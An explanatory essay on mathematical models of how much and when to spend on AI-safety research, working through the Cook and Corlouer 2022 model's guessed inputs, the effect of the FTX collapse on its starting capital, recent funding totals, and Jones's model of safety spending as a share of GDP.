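# Setting the inputs of AI-safety funding models from expert guesses, and what such inputs can support

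## What a safety-funding model calculates and which numbers it needs

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems under human control and stop them from doing catastrophic harm. Companies, governments and philanthropists fund it, and a few economists and philanthropic researchers have built mathematical models of how much these funders should spend, and when. A funding model is a set of equations that takes assumptions about AI risk and about what money can buy, and produces a recommended amount of spending or a timetable for it. In many models, the deadline for doing enough safety research is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do.

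A modeller must choose values for the inputs before solving the equations. Nobody has measured the inputs that matter most, so modellers use their own guesses or take guesses from surveys, grantmakers or neighbouring fields. How reliable a model's recommendation is depends on how good those guesses are and how much a bad one changes the result.

### Spend now or invest

A funder with money for AI safety can hire researchers this year, or invest the money and hire more of them later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay built around an early model, explains that spending early makes it more likely that enough research exists if AGI comes soon, while spending later funds more research in total because the money has earned investment returns. The funder has to choose without knowing whether AGI will come soon. Philanthropists in every field face some version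 of this choice, and *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) covers the general problem, in which costs and interest rates can change over time and other funders respond to what the patient funder does.

The sums involved have become large. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. It is not yet clear which causes the new donors will favour, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

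Donors already argue about timing without equations. According to *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for earlier giving, a dollar spent in 2026 buys things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because elections pass and political positions harden. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note which its publisher calls rough, leans toward later giving for people who give money, because waiting lets resources compound and a field with two years left would struggle to absorb tens of billions of dollars. The note separates the probability of each arrival date of advanced AI from the good a funder could do if that date were correct. The decision depends on both, and a model multiplies them consistently.

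### The basic equations

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, show that if one turns off the optional features of their larger model, three equations remain:

dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(R(t)) dt, where Q(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀)))

M is the funder's capital, which grows at the rate r and falls by x, the amount the funder spends in a year. R is the stock of safety research, and spending x dollars in a year adds x^η to it. Q is the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives when the stock is R. The funder maximizes U, the sum of the chances of success in each possible arrival year, each weighted by the probability p(t) that AGI arrives that year. The solution is a **spending schedule**, the share of its capital that the funder spends each year.

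The growth rate r measures how fast the capital that donors will devote to AI safety grows. It depends on new donors as well as investment returns, so the long records of stock market returns aren't enough to estimate it. Forethought puts past growth of the effective altruism community, the donor movement that has paid for much of the field, at 10 to 25 percent a year. If a funder extrapolates that range for a decade, the starting money grows to between about 2.6 and 9.3 times its original amount.

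The **returns exponent**, η, sets how fast returns to spending diminish within a year. Doubling spending doubles progress if η = 1, but raises it by only about 23 percent if η = 0.3. A low exponent therefore favors spreading spending over time. With η = 0.3, spending 100 units in a single year adds about 4 units of research, while spending 10 units a year for ten years adds about 20. The blog post *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) gives an everyday example. Suppose a charity will receive $1 million this year and $10 million next year from other people, and a donor with $200,000 will give it at least half of that this year. The remaining $100,000 would raise the charity's income by about 9 percent this year, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but by only 1 percent next year. The post does not calculate the effect on progress, but under the formula with η = 0.3, the remaining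 $100,000 would add roughly four and a half times as much progress this year as next year.

Estimating η requires observing how much safety progress followed from different levels of spending, but there is no accepted unit of safety progress. Cook and Corlouer count research in "semi-arbitrary units" of effort, adjusted for quality and relevance. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power and says outright that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Spending records and counts of papers and researchers exist, but turning them into a measure of progress requires judging which papers brought safe AGI nearer, which is most of what the estimate was meant to establish.

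**Timelines** are the probability distribution p(t) over the year in which AGI arrives. AGI has not arrived yet, so there are no past cases from which to estimate p(t). Forecasters can extrapolate trends in what AI systems do, but they still have to decide which trend matters and what level of it counts as AGI.

**Difficulty** means how much safety work it takes before success becomes likely. Two constants express it here. R₀ is the research stock at which the chance of success reaches one half, and l sets how abruptly the chance rises around that point. The resulting curve is S-shaped, so extra research helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again once success is nearly assured. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a probability distribution over the total research spending that safety will require. This is much the same, since the chance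 that a given amount of spending is enough is the chance that the requirement is no larger. There are no observations from which to estimate either the constants or the distribution, because no one has built AGI and seen whether the safety research was enough.

These inputs are also less separable than they appear. Because R accumulates in units of x^η, changing η changes the unit in which R₀ is stated. Spending 100 units at once yields about 4 units of research at η = 0.3 and about 16 at η = 0.6. A modeller who raises η without adjusting R₀ therefore also makes the problem much easier, perhaps unintentionally.

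### A two-period example

A simplified, invented example shows how the inputs offset one another. Its figures come from the formula below, not from any published model.

A funder has 100 units of money. AGI arrives after period 1 with probability p, and otherwise after period 2. Unspent money grows by 50 percent between the periods. The probability of success is proportional to the research stock when AGI arrives, so there is no S-curve yet. If the funder spends x in period 1 and the rest in period 2, the stock is x^η after the first period and x^η + (1.5(100 − x))^η after the second. Research from period 1 counts whenever AGI comes. Research from period 2 counts only if AGI waits, which has probability 1 − p. So the funder maximises

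x^η + (1 − p) · 1.5^η · (100 − x)^η

and setting the derivative to zero gives

x / (100 − x) = [(1 − p) · 1.5^η]^(−1/(1 − η)).

The best first-period spending, in units out of 100, comes out as follows.

| Probability that AGI arrives early | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 55 | 54 | 49 |
| p = 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| p = 0.5 | 67 | 69 | 75 |
| p = 0.8 | 85 | 89 | 97 |

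Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 raises first-period spending from 54 to 89 when η is 0.3. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.6 raises it only from 67 to 75 when p is 0.5. In this example, a funder who is badly wrong about timelines will misjudge first-period spending by more than one who is badly wrong about returns.

The exponent η matters little near the row for p = 1/3 because saving and spending are equally good there, apart from diminishing returns. A saved unit grows by half but has a one-in-three chance of arriving too late, and 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. Diminishing returns favour an even split over time, so the funder spends 60 units now and 40 × 1.5 = 60 later, whatever η is. If early AGI is more likely than that, she shifts spending towards the first period, and a higher η makes the shift larger because uneven spending wastes less. If early AGI is less likely, a higher η shifts spending towards the second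 period. Whether milder diminishing returns call for faster or slower spending therefore depends on p and on the growth of the money.

A fuller model also finds that shorter timelines favor faster spending. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a funder sets its spending once a decade over two centuries, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is required. With a median arrival date around 2050, optimal spending peaked at about 3 percent of capital a year. With a median ten years away, it peaked at 5 percent a year in the first decade. With a median a century away, the optimal plan was to spend nothing for fifty years and about 1 percent a year after that.

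### What the S-curve changes

The two-period funder would spend the same share of her money first whether she had 100 units or 100,000. That is a product of assuming proportional success, and the S-curve takes it away. The effect is easiest to see with the steepest possible S, a step, where success is certain once the research stock reaches a threshold and impossible below it. (These figures too are illustrative; η stays at 0.3.)

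If the threshold is 3, reaching it in period 1 costs 39 units. The funder should spend at least that much immediately and is then safe whenever AGI comes. A threshold of 3.9 is 30 percent higher but costs 93 units, more than twice as much. At a threshold of 5, even spending all 100 units in period 1 buys only 4 units of research. Early AGI then means failure regardless, so p no longer affects the decision, and nearly any split between the periods reaches 5 by the end of the second. At 7 no split is enough, so the schedule makes no difference. A higher threshold therefore calls for more early spending only while the budget can still reach it in period 1. Beyond that point, there is no reason to favor early spending.

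A funder with 100 units cannot reach a threshold of 5 in period 1, but one with 250 units can reach it immediately by spending 214. Cook and Corlouer found a similar pattern with a smooth S-curve, where a rich funder spends enough to reach the steep middle right away and a poorer one saves to reach it later. A smooth curve makes the jumps less abrupt, but it can still leave several schedules that are each better than any similar schedule. Cook and Corlouer warn that their numerical method does not always find the best one overall.

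### When to spend, and how much

All of these calculations take a budget as given and work out when to spend it. Other models calculate what share of a whole society's income should go to reducing AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out the best share of GDP to spend when a single risk of extinction comes at the end of a fixed period. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, work out what share of consumption a society would give up every year to eliminate the risk.

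Deciding how much to spend and deciding when to spend it require different inputs. Jones's model needs the overall size of the risk, because safety spending has to compete with everything else people could buy. The size of the risk matters much less for timing. Cook and Corlouer point out that adding cases in which AGI goes well or badly whatever anybody does leaves the best schedule in their model unchanged, because those cases scale or shift every schedule's score in the same way. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent and someone who thinks it is 50 percent can therefore agree on when to spend but disagree widely on how much.

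The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because even a model of when to spend includes some assumption about what else the money is for. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a timing model that assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives. An earlier draft assigned it none, and the optimum was then to spend a much larger percentage of the budget each decade.

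### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration", used for both families of model, can mislead. To an economist, calibrating a model means choosing values for its inputs so that one can solve it. Those values can come from good data, as they often do for interest rates, or from one person's hunch. Jones calibrates in this sense when he sets the extinction risk without any mitigation at 1 percent as a baseline. Gan presents results from a "calibrated scenario" and explains that its numbers rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not statistical estimates.

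Forecasters use "calibration" to describe a track record. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the predictions they make with 70 percent confidence come true, which can be checked by counting over many predictions. Calibrating a model to a forecaster's opinion does not make the forecaster well calibrated. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is also little evidence that the forecaster is right about η, which no event will reveal, or about the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

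## Inputs guessed by the modeller: the 2022 AGI-safety spending model

The spending model that Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published in October 2022 has about 40 inputs that a user can set. Cook chose the values used in the published results and wrote, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." Corlouer did not necessarily endorse these values, and both urged readers to enter their own. Cook also explained his reasoning for most of the guesses, so readers can see what those are based on.

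### Research, influence and preparedness

The three basic equations of the previous section describe a funder who buys only research. The full model has a second stock, influence. Research (R) is what would let people make AGI go well if they had complete control over the system: technical knowledge, skilled researchers, and safe AI models that the safety community can deploy. Influence (I) is the community's degree of control over how AGI gets built, whether through personal connections or through legislation. A single funder holds all the money (M), and each year spends x_R on research and x_I on influence:

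dM/dt = r(t)·M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^(η_R) · R^(α_R) + λ_R·R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I) · I^(α_I) · c(t) + λ_I·I

The two η's are returns exponents. An α above zero means that a larger stock makes further progress cheaper, and an α below zero means that it makes progress dearer. The λ's are negative, and set how fast each stock loses its value. The factor c(t) is the amount of influence a dollar buys compared with 2015, which falls as more groups compete to sway AI developers. (Cook and Corlouer print a minus sign before the last term of the influence equation. Combined with their negative λ_I, that would make influence grow by itself, so the plus sign here follows their verbal description.)

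Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ sets the relative weight of research and influence, and ρ sets how well one can substitute for the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, preparedness comes to depend only on the scarcer stock. Cook chose 0.3, explaining that he saw the problem as mainly technical but thought that in practice nobody could solve it without influencing AI developers. That value doesn't quite match his belief, because with any ρ above zero, a funder with no influence can still reach any level of preparedness by buying enough research. Influence is indispensable only if ρ is zero or less.

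Preparedness replaces R in the S-curve. The funder maximises the same sum as before, except that the full model discounts it by 2 percent a year. The discount represents the risk of other catastrophes that would make the safety work useless. At 2 percent, a success in 2100 counts about a fifth as much as one in 2022. The model also has an optional "fire alarm", a short warning period before AGI in which the funder can spend some of its remaining money. It is off in the main results.

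### The guesses and their intervals

For most inputs, Cook gave a 90 percent interval along with his best guess. The last column below gives both in more familiar terms, with the interval in brackets.

| Input | Guess | 90% interval | In other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research spending, η_R | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Doubling spending adds 23% to a year's research (7% to 52%) |
| Returns to influence spending, η_I | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Doubling spending adds 15% to a year's gain in influence (7% to 41%) |
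| Effect of existing research on new research, α_R | 0 | −1.5 to 1 | Doubling the stock changes the yield of spending by 0% (−65% to +100%) |
| Effect of existing influence on new influence, α_I | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 | Doubling the stock changes the yield of spending by +23% (−41% to +100%) |
| Loss of research, λ_R | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 | Half loses its value in 23 years (3.5 to 69 years) |
| Loss of influence, λ_I | −0.25 | −3 to −0.15 | Half loses its value in 2.8 years (12 weeks to 4.6 years) |
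| Lowest level of c(t) | 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 | Influence ends up costing 50 times its 2015 price (10 to 1,000 times) |
| Current growth of capital | 20% | 5% to 40% | Capital doubles in 3.5 years (1.7 to 14 years) |
| Eventual growth of capital | 8.5% | 3% to 15% | Capital doubles in 8 years (4.6 to 23 years) |
| Discount rate, d | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | Success in 2100 counts 21% as much as success in 2022 (68% to 2%) |
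| Starting money | $4bn | $1bn to $15bn | A quarter of the guess to nearly four times it |

Some of these intervals allow for an effect in either direction, because the direction is unknown. More research might open up questions that people can work on in parallel and draw talented people into the field. It might also leave the field stuck on a few problems that few people can solve, and give newcomers more to read before they can contribute. Cook could not tell which effect was larger, and abstained by setting the "best guess" for α_R at zero.

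Cook estimated the starting stocks of research and influence by reconstructing past spending. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, had given $243.5 million to the field since 2015. Cook very roughly sorted its grants into $132 million for research and $111 million for influence. He assumed they made up two-thirds of all spending, which gives totals of $198 million and $167 million. He then guessed that research spending had grown 25 percent a year since 2005 and influence spending 40 percent a year since 2015.

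### Returns exponents from the Pareto rule

Cook explained the exponent using the Pareto rule, that 20 percent of the effort yields 80 percent of the results. If progress equals spending to the power η, then the top fraction x of a year's spending yields a fraction x^η of that year's progress. At η = 0.15, the top fifth of spending yields 0.2^0.15, or 79 percent, close to the rule's 80 percent. At the 0.2 he chose for influence, it yields 72 percent. At the 0.3 he chose for research, it yields 62 percent, so his guess implies that progress in safety research is concentrated in the top fifth of spending, but less than under the Pareto rule.

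The formula gives the progress from the *first* fifth of the money. Applying the Pareto rule, which is about the *best* fifth, relies on the unstated assumption that the funder pays for the best projects first.

Suppose there are 100 possible projects costing $1 million each, and the best 20 would produce 80 percent of the total progress. A funder who has $20 million and can recognise those 20 projects gets 80 percent of the progress, which implies an η of about 0.14. A funder who chooses blindly among the same projects gets, on average, 20 percent of the progress for $20 million and 40 percent for $40 million, so progress is proportional to her spending and η is 1. A grantmaker with good but imperfect judgment, who gets half the total progress from her first $20 million, has an η of about 0.43.

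So someone could know precisely how unequal safety projects are and still not know η, because it also depends on how well grantmakers can rank projects in advance. The possible data sources that Cook listed have the same gap. They were citation counts, estimates of researchers' output, and karma on the Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers post work and readers vote on it. All of these measure how unequal research looks afterwards. (He did not report an estimate from any of them.)

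Cook also expected steeply diminishing returns to spending on influence because its prices vary so widely. A community builder costs on the order of $100,000 a year, while investing in AI companies to influence their decisions may cost on the order of $100 million a year. But the price range alone doesn't show that returns diminish, since the $100 million might buy a thousand times as much influence. Cook's guess of η = 0.2 implies that raising the whole annual influence budget from $100,000 to $100 million makes the yearly gain only four times as large. At 0.5, the top of his interval, the gain is 32 times as large. Anyone who thinks a funder with $100 million a year could do more than four times as well as one who can pay a single community builder would need a higher exponent than Cook's.

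The exponents also stay fixed for the whole period, which Cook and Corlouer acknowledged as a limitation. In 2022 funders seemed to have too few staff to vet grants and too few good projects that could absorb a lot of money. Cook and Corlouer expected that grantmakers could seed new projects and build capacity, so that returns would diminish less steeply later. They could have let η vary over time, but the user would then have had to guess a whole curve instead of one number.

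### How long research and influence last

A depreciation rate is hard to guess directly, so Cook instead considered what fraction of today's research on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) would still be useful if AGI doesn't come until 2050, which is easier to picture. He guessed between 1 and 30 percent. A stock that decays at the rate λ has a fraction e^(λt) left after t years, so λ is the natural logarithm of the surviving fraction divided by the number of years.

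The published arithmetic has two mistakes. Cook and Corlouer divide by 38 years, but the period from 2022 to 2050 is 28 years. They also give −0.12 for both ends of the range, which is correct for ln 0.01 / 38, but ln 0.30 / 38 is −0.03. With both mistakes corrected, the range runs from −0.16 to −0.04.

Cook settled on −0.03 a year. That is the slow end of the range if one divides by 38 and outside the range if one divides by 28, because at that rate 43 percent of the research from 2022 would still be useful in 2050. One can defend the choice by arguing that the question was only about language models and other safety research might age better. The mistakes are small compared with the uncertainty he had already declared. His 90 percent interval runs from less than half a percent of the 2022 research still being useful in 2050 to 76 percent.

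Cook set the length of the optional fire alarm in a similar way, by guessing how far a less cautious competitor would be behind a leading company that had built AGI but was holding it back because it seemed unsafe. He guessed half a year, with an interval from one month to two years.

Influence decays much faster in the model, with half of it gone in under three years. The companies that the safety community has influence over may stop being the leading ones, and any given amount of influence counts for less as more companies and people work on AGI. New influence also gets more expensive. Cook drew the curve for this, c(t), by setting it at 1 in 2015 and guessing that it had fallen to 0.9 by 2017 and 0.6 by 2022, with an eventual floor of 0.02. In the model's output, influence spending falls more sharply than research spending after the 2030s, which Cook and Corlouer attribute to the steep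 rise in competition they had assumed in c(t).

### Difficulty from two answers

The S-curve still needs a slope, l, and a midpoint, which is now a level of preparedness, S₀. Nobody has an intuition about S₀, because preparedness has no natural unit. The user instead states the chance q that AGI would go well if it arrived this year, given the research and influence that already exist. Together with the slope, this fixes the curve, and the extra preparedness that it takes to reach even odds is

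ln((1 − q) / q) / l

Cook and Corlouer defined three levels of difficulty. The last column comes from applying the formula to them.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI came this year | Slope l | Extra preparedness needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 |

The hard problem needs almost twelve times as much additional preparedness as the easy one, mostly because the slopes differ. If the slope were 0.10 in all three cases, the additional preparedness needed would be 11 for the easy problem, 22 for the medium and 32 for the hard, so the hard problem would need only about three times as much as the easy one. This reliance on the slope is uncomfortable because very few people have a view on how much one more unit of preparedness would improve the odds, whereas many have a view on the other input, whether AGI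 would go well today. The paper itself gives two slopes for the medium case, 0.10 in a footnote and 0.15 in the list of best guesses. Using 0.15 reduces the additional preparedness needed in that case from 22 to 15. Neither difficulty input has a 90 percent interval.

Even the probability q is easy to get wrong. Cook and Corlouer ask users to exclude cases where AGI goes well or badly regardless of anyone's efforts, since these don't affect the best schedule. Someone might give a 60 percent chance that AGI goes well no matter what, a 20 percent chance that it goes badly no matter what, and a 20 percent chance that effort matters. If she thinks today's preparations would succeed one time in ten when effort matters, her overall chance that AGI would go well if it came this year is 62 percent, but she should enter 10 percent. Entering 62 percent would imply that the chance of success was already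 better than even and that most of the useful work was done.

### The recommended spending

Cook and Corlouer combined the three levels of difficulty with three timelines. The short timeline has a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and 50 percent by 2030. The other two have medians of 2040 and 2050, with 75 percent by 2060 and 2075. (The model fits a smooth curve through each pair of points.) All other inputs stayed at Cook's guesses. These are the approximate average shares of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

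| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The bottom row is less certain than it looks, because the paper gives different figures for the same results in different places. It gives both 8 and 6 percent for the hard case with a 2040 median, and 5, 6.5 and 9 percent for the hard case with a 2050 median.

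Greater difficulty raises the recommended rate when timelines are short, but lowers it when they are long. This is probably because of the threshold effect from the previous section. A funder with decades to go can save until a hard problem comes within reach, but if the median is eight years away, she probably can't wait that long. So even if she knows AGI safety is hard, she also needs a view on timelines to decide whether to hurry. In all nine cases the model splits the money roughly equally between research and influence, though the authors warn that different returns exponents could easily change the split.

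All nine rates are above the community's 2022 spending, which the authors put at no more than 3 percent of its capital a year. They found that the best schedule raised the chance of success by between 1.6 percent (hard, 2050) and 39 percent (medium, 2030), compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, they give the gain as 15 percent in their table but around 30 percent in their discussion. These gains are relative, so if the best schedule gives a 32 percent chance of success, a 15 percent gain is about four percentage points.

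Cook and Corlouer also cite a second model of their own as support for faster spending. In it, the funder has a growing stock of capacity (money, skills, people and trust) and uses it up on direct work that soon loses its value. With a 2030 median, the best rate in this model is 5 to 10 percent of capacity a year, and with the later medians it is no more than about 3 percent. These rates aren't directly comparable with the community's 3 percent, because training a new researcher counts as spending in the main model and as saving in this one. The second model also reuses many of the same guesses, including a returns exponent of 0.3 and most of the competition curve, so even close agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the guesses are right. When Cook later drew nearly all the main model's inputs at random from distributions, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year.

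### Starting money and the collapse of FTX

Most of these inputs will never face a test. Starting money faced one within three weeks.

Cook began with Forbes's wealth estimates from 6 October 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had $8.2 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had $17 billion. Other donors in the effective altruism community had about $7.1 billion, for a total of $32.3 billion. Cook supposed that about 15 percent of this was for AI safety and concluded that starting money was at least $4 billion. (Exactly 15 percent would be $4.8 billion.) The 15 percent was a rough figure. He noted that Open Philanthropy had spent $157 million of roughly $1.5 billion on AI, which is 10 percent. Using the $243.5 million he gives elsewhere for that AI spending, the share is 16 percent.

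The model came out on 24 October. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried's fortune was gone. Without his fortune, the total is $15.3 billion, and 15 percent of that is $2.3 billion. Shrinking the $4 billion in proportion instead gives $1.9 billion.

Both figures are inside Cook's interval of $1 billion to $15 billion, but this is weak support for the guess because the top of the interval is fifteen times the bottom. The headline results also use the $4 billion, not the interval. Cook and Corlouer calculated that the funder's discounted chance of success is 0.317 with the full $4 billion and 0.219, or 69 percent as much, with half of it. If the model is right about everything else, losing Bankman-Fried therefore reduced the funder's chance of success by something like 30 percent. The chance varies much more across the interval. It would be somewhere between 0.09 and 0.22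 at $1 billion, and somewhere between 0.39 and 0.67 at $15 billion.

FTX's collapse also undermined Cook's estimate of how fast the community's capital was growing. He had based it on the rise from $10 billion in 2015, by his estimate, to $32.3 billion in mid-2022, which he calculated as 21 percent a year and rounded to 20. But most of that rise was Bankman-Fried's wealth. Without it, capital grew from $10 billion to $15.3 billion, or only about 6 percent a year, close to the bottom of the input's interval of 5 to 40 percent. Both guesses were too high for the same reason, which someone checking the inputs one at a time could have missed because each was still within its stated range.

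They also moved the answer in the same direction. A poorer funder in this model saves more. When the authors tried slower growth, the best spending rate also fell, though it stayed above what the community was spending at the time. Having less capital also narrows the gap between actual and recommended spending by making the same spending a larger share of the total. The $80 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021 is 2 percent of $4 billion, but 3.5 percent of $2.3 billion.

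Even without foreseeing the fraud, a reader in October 2022 could see from the inputs that more than half of the estimated wealth belonged to one man in a volatile industry.

### Safety philanthropy in 2025 and 2026

Giving has since grown far beyond its 2022 level. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, remains the largest funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

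The most detailed count of the whole field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund compiles from public information and its own best guesses. It lists thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
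| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Sum | about $570m | about $1,850m |

The sums count some money twice, because some of these funders give to each other. Some of the 2026 figures are also uncertain. Manifund took Longview's $200 million from a target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an extrapolation from $130 million of grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising but has not yet listed publicly. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare.

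The total depends on who estimates it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times philanthropic giving to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, about the same as the bulletin's sum for 2025, even though the largest funder more than doubled its commitments between those years. The totals are therefore probably accurate to within a factor of two, but not much better.

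The 2022 model recommended spending 5 to 35 percent of capital a year, which is $200 million to $1.4 billion on the original $4 billion. Giving in 2025 falls within that range and the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 is above it, but the rates apply to whatever capital exists at the time. If the $4 billion had grown by 20 percent a year for four years with no spending, it would have reached $8.3 billion, and $1.85 billion would be 22 percent of that. If the starting capital had been $2.3 billion, it would have reached $4.8 billion, and the rate would be 39 percent, higher than any of the nine recommendations.

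More likely, the capital is now larger than the guess. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged equity worth $112 billion, and if 15 percent of that went to AI safety, the share Cook assumed, it would add $17 billion. The bulletin reports yearly giving but not the capital behind it, and it isn't clear how much of these fortunes will go to AI safety. The model's case that 2026 giving would match depends on that amount. Expected giving is 35 percent of $5.3 billion, which would match the most urgent case, and 5 percent of $37 billion, which would match the most patient one.

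Capital in Cook and Corlouer's model grows smoothly in proportion to itself, which they admitted is a poor description of a field where most growth comes from large new donors. They tried a version with a stream of new funders and doubted that it would change the recommendations much. Capital has changed less steadily than that in the four years since, with $17 billion disappearing in one month and possibly as much again arriving after a single stock market listing.

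The assumption of a single funder has also become less accurate, though perhaps by less than the number of new funders suggests. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving made 72 percent of the grants in 2025 and will make 54 percent in 2026. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects about $1 billion for its AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz started with Cari Tuna. In October 2022, Bankman-Fried held 53 percent of the community's estimated wealth. Four years later, more than half of the field's expected giving depends on another single fortune, and a fall in its value would again lower both the starting money and the growth rate.

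## Inputs set as ranges or borrowed from a scenario: two economic models

Cook used his own best guess for each missing number. Two economists with similar gaps filled them differently. Jones gave most of his unknown inputs a wide range, with a baseline value near the middle. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, took his judgments about risk from a forecasting group's published scenario.

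### A risk that money can partly remove

The single extinction risk in Jones's model comes after T years. Until then a society can spend part of its income on lowering the risk, and it can't consume what it spends. Future generations count for nothing in the baseline, so the only benefit is the remaining lives of people already alive. Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · e^(−αNx)

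where N people each spend x. δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. φ is the share of that risk that money could ever eliminate, so (1 − φ)δ₀ remains however much the society spends. The constant α sets how fast spending works on the avoidable part, φδ₀. Since few people have a feel for α, he states it through ξ, the share of the avoidable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove. If the society spends a share s of its GDP in each of the T years, a fraction (1 − ξ)^(sT) of the avoidable risk remains.

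With a baseline of δ₀ = 1 percent and φ = ξ = 0.5, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5 percent.

These are the model's inputs. A uniform range treats every value inside it as equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Uniform range | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% | Set well below the medians in surveys of AI researchers |
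| Share that money can eliminate, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | None given |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 | None given |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 | US government valuations |
| Years until the risk comes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 | A judgment from recent AI progress |
| Curvature of utility, θ | 2 | Fixed | A conventional value |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed | A conventional value |
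| Weight on future generations | 0 | Fixed | A deliberately cautious choice |

Of these inputs, the value of life has the best outside evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency and Department of Transportation use figures of about $10 million or more per life when they judge safety rules, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Economists mostly infer such figures from the extra pay that workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the value of preventing everyone's death at once. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death, because a population can replace individuals who die through reproduction.

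There is no evidence from which to extrapolate values for φ and ξ. φ is a share, so its range of 0 to 1 excludes nothing, and 0.5 is just the midpoint. The range for ξ excludes a good deal, although it doesn't appear to.

### From 40 percent of GDP to 15.8

Jones gives an approximation that shows where his large numbers come from:

s ≈ WTP − 1 / (ξT)

WTP is the society's willingness to pay to remove all the avoidable risk. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live has a life worth $10 million. When the risk arrives in ten years, she will have 30 years left, worth $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. The avoidable risk is 0.5 percent, and 0.5 percent of 120 is 0.6, or 60 percent of a year's GDP. The second term adjusts for how well the spending works. With ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, it is 1/5, and subtracting those 20 percentage points leaves 40 percent of GDP a year.

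He warns that the approximation fails for numbers this large. It understates how fast the benefit of each further dollar falls as the avoidable risk shrinks. Using the full curve, with its exact coefficient, lowers the optimum to about 21 percent. The approximation also values each dollar of consumption equally, however little consumption remains. Losing another dollar hurts people more once they have given up a fifth of their income, and allowing for that lowers the optimum to 15.8 percent.

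He then changed the inputs one at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| δ₀ = 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| δ₀ = 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
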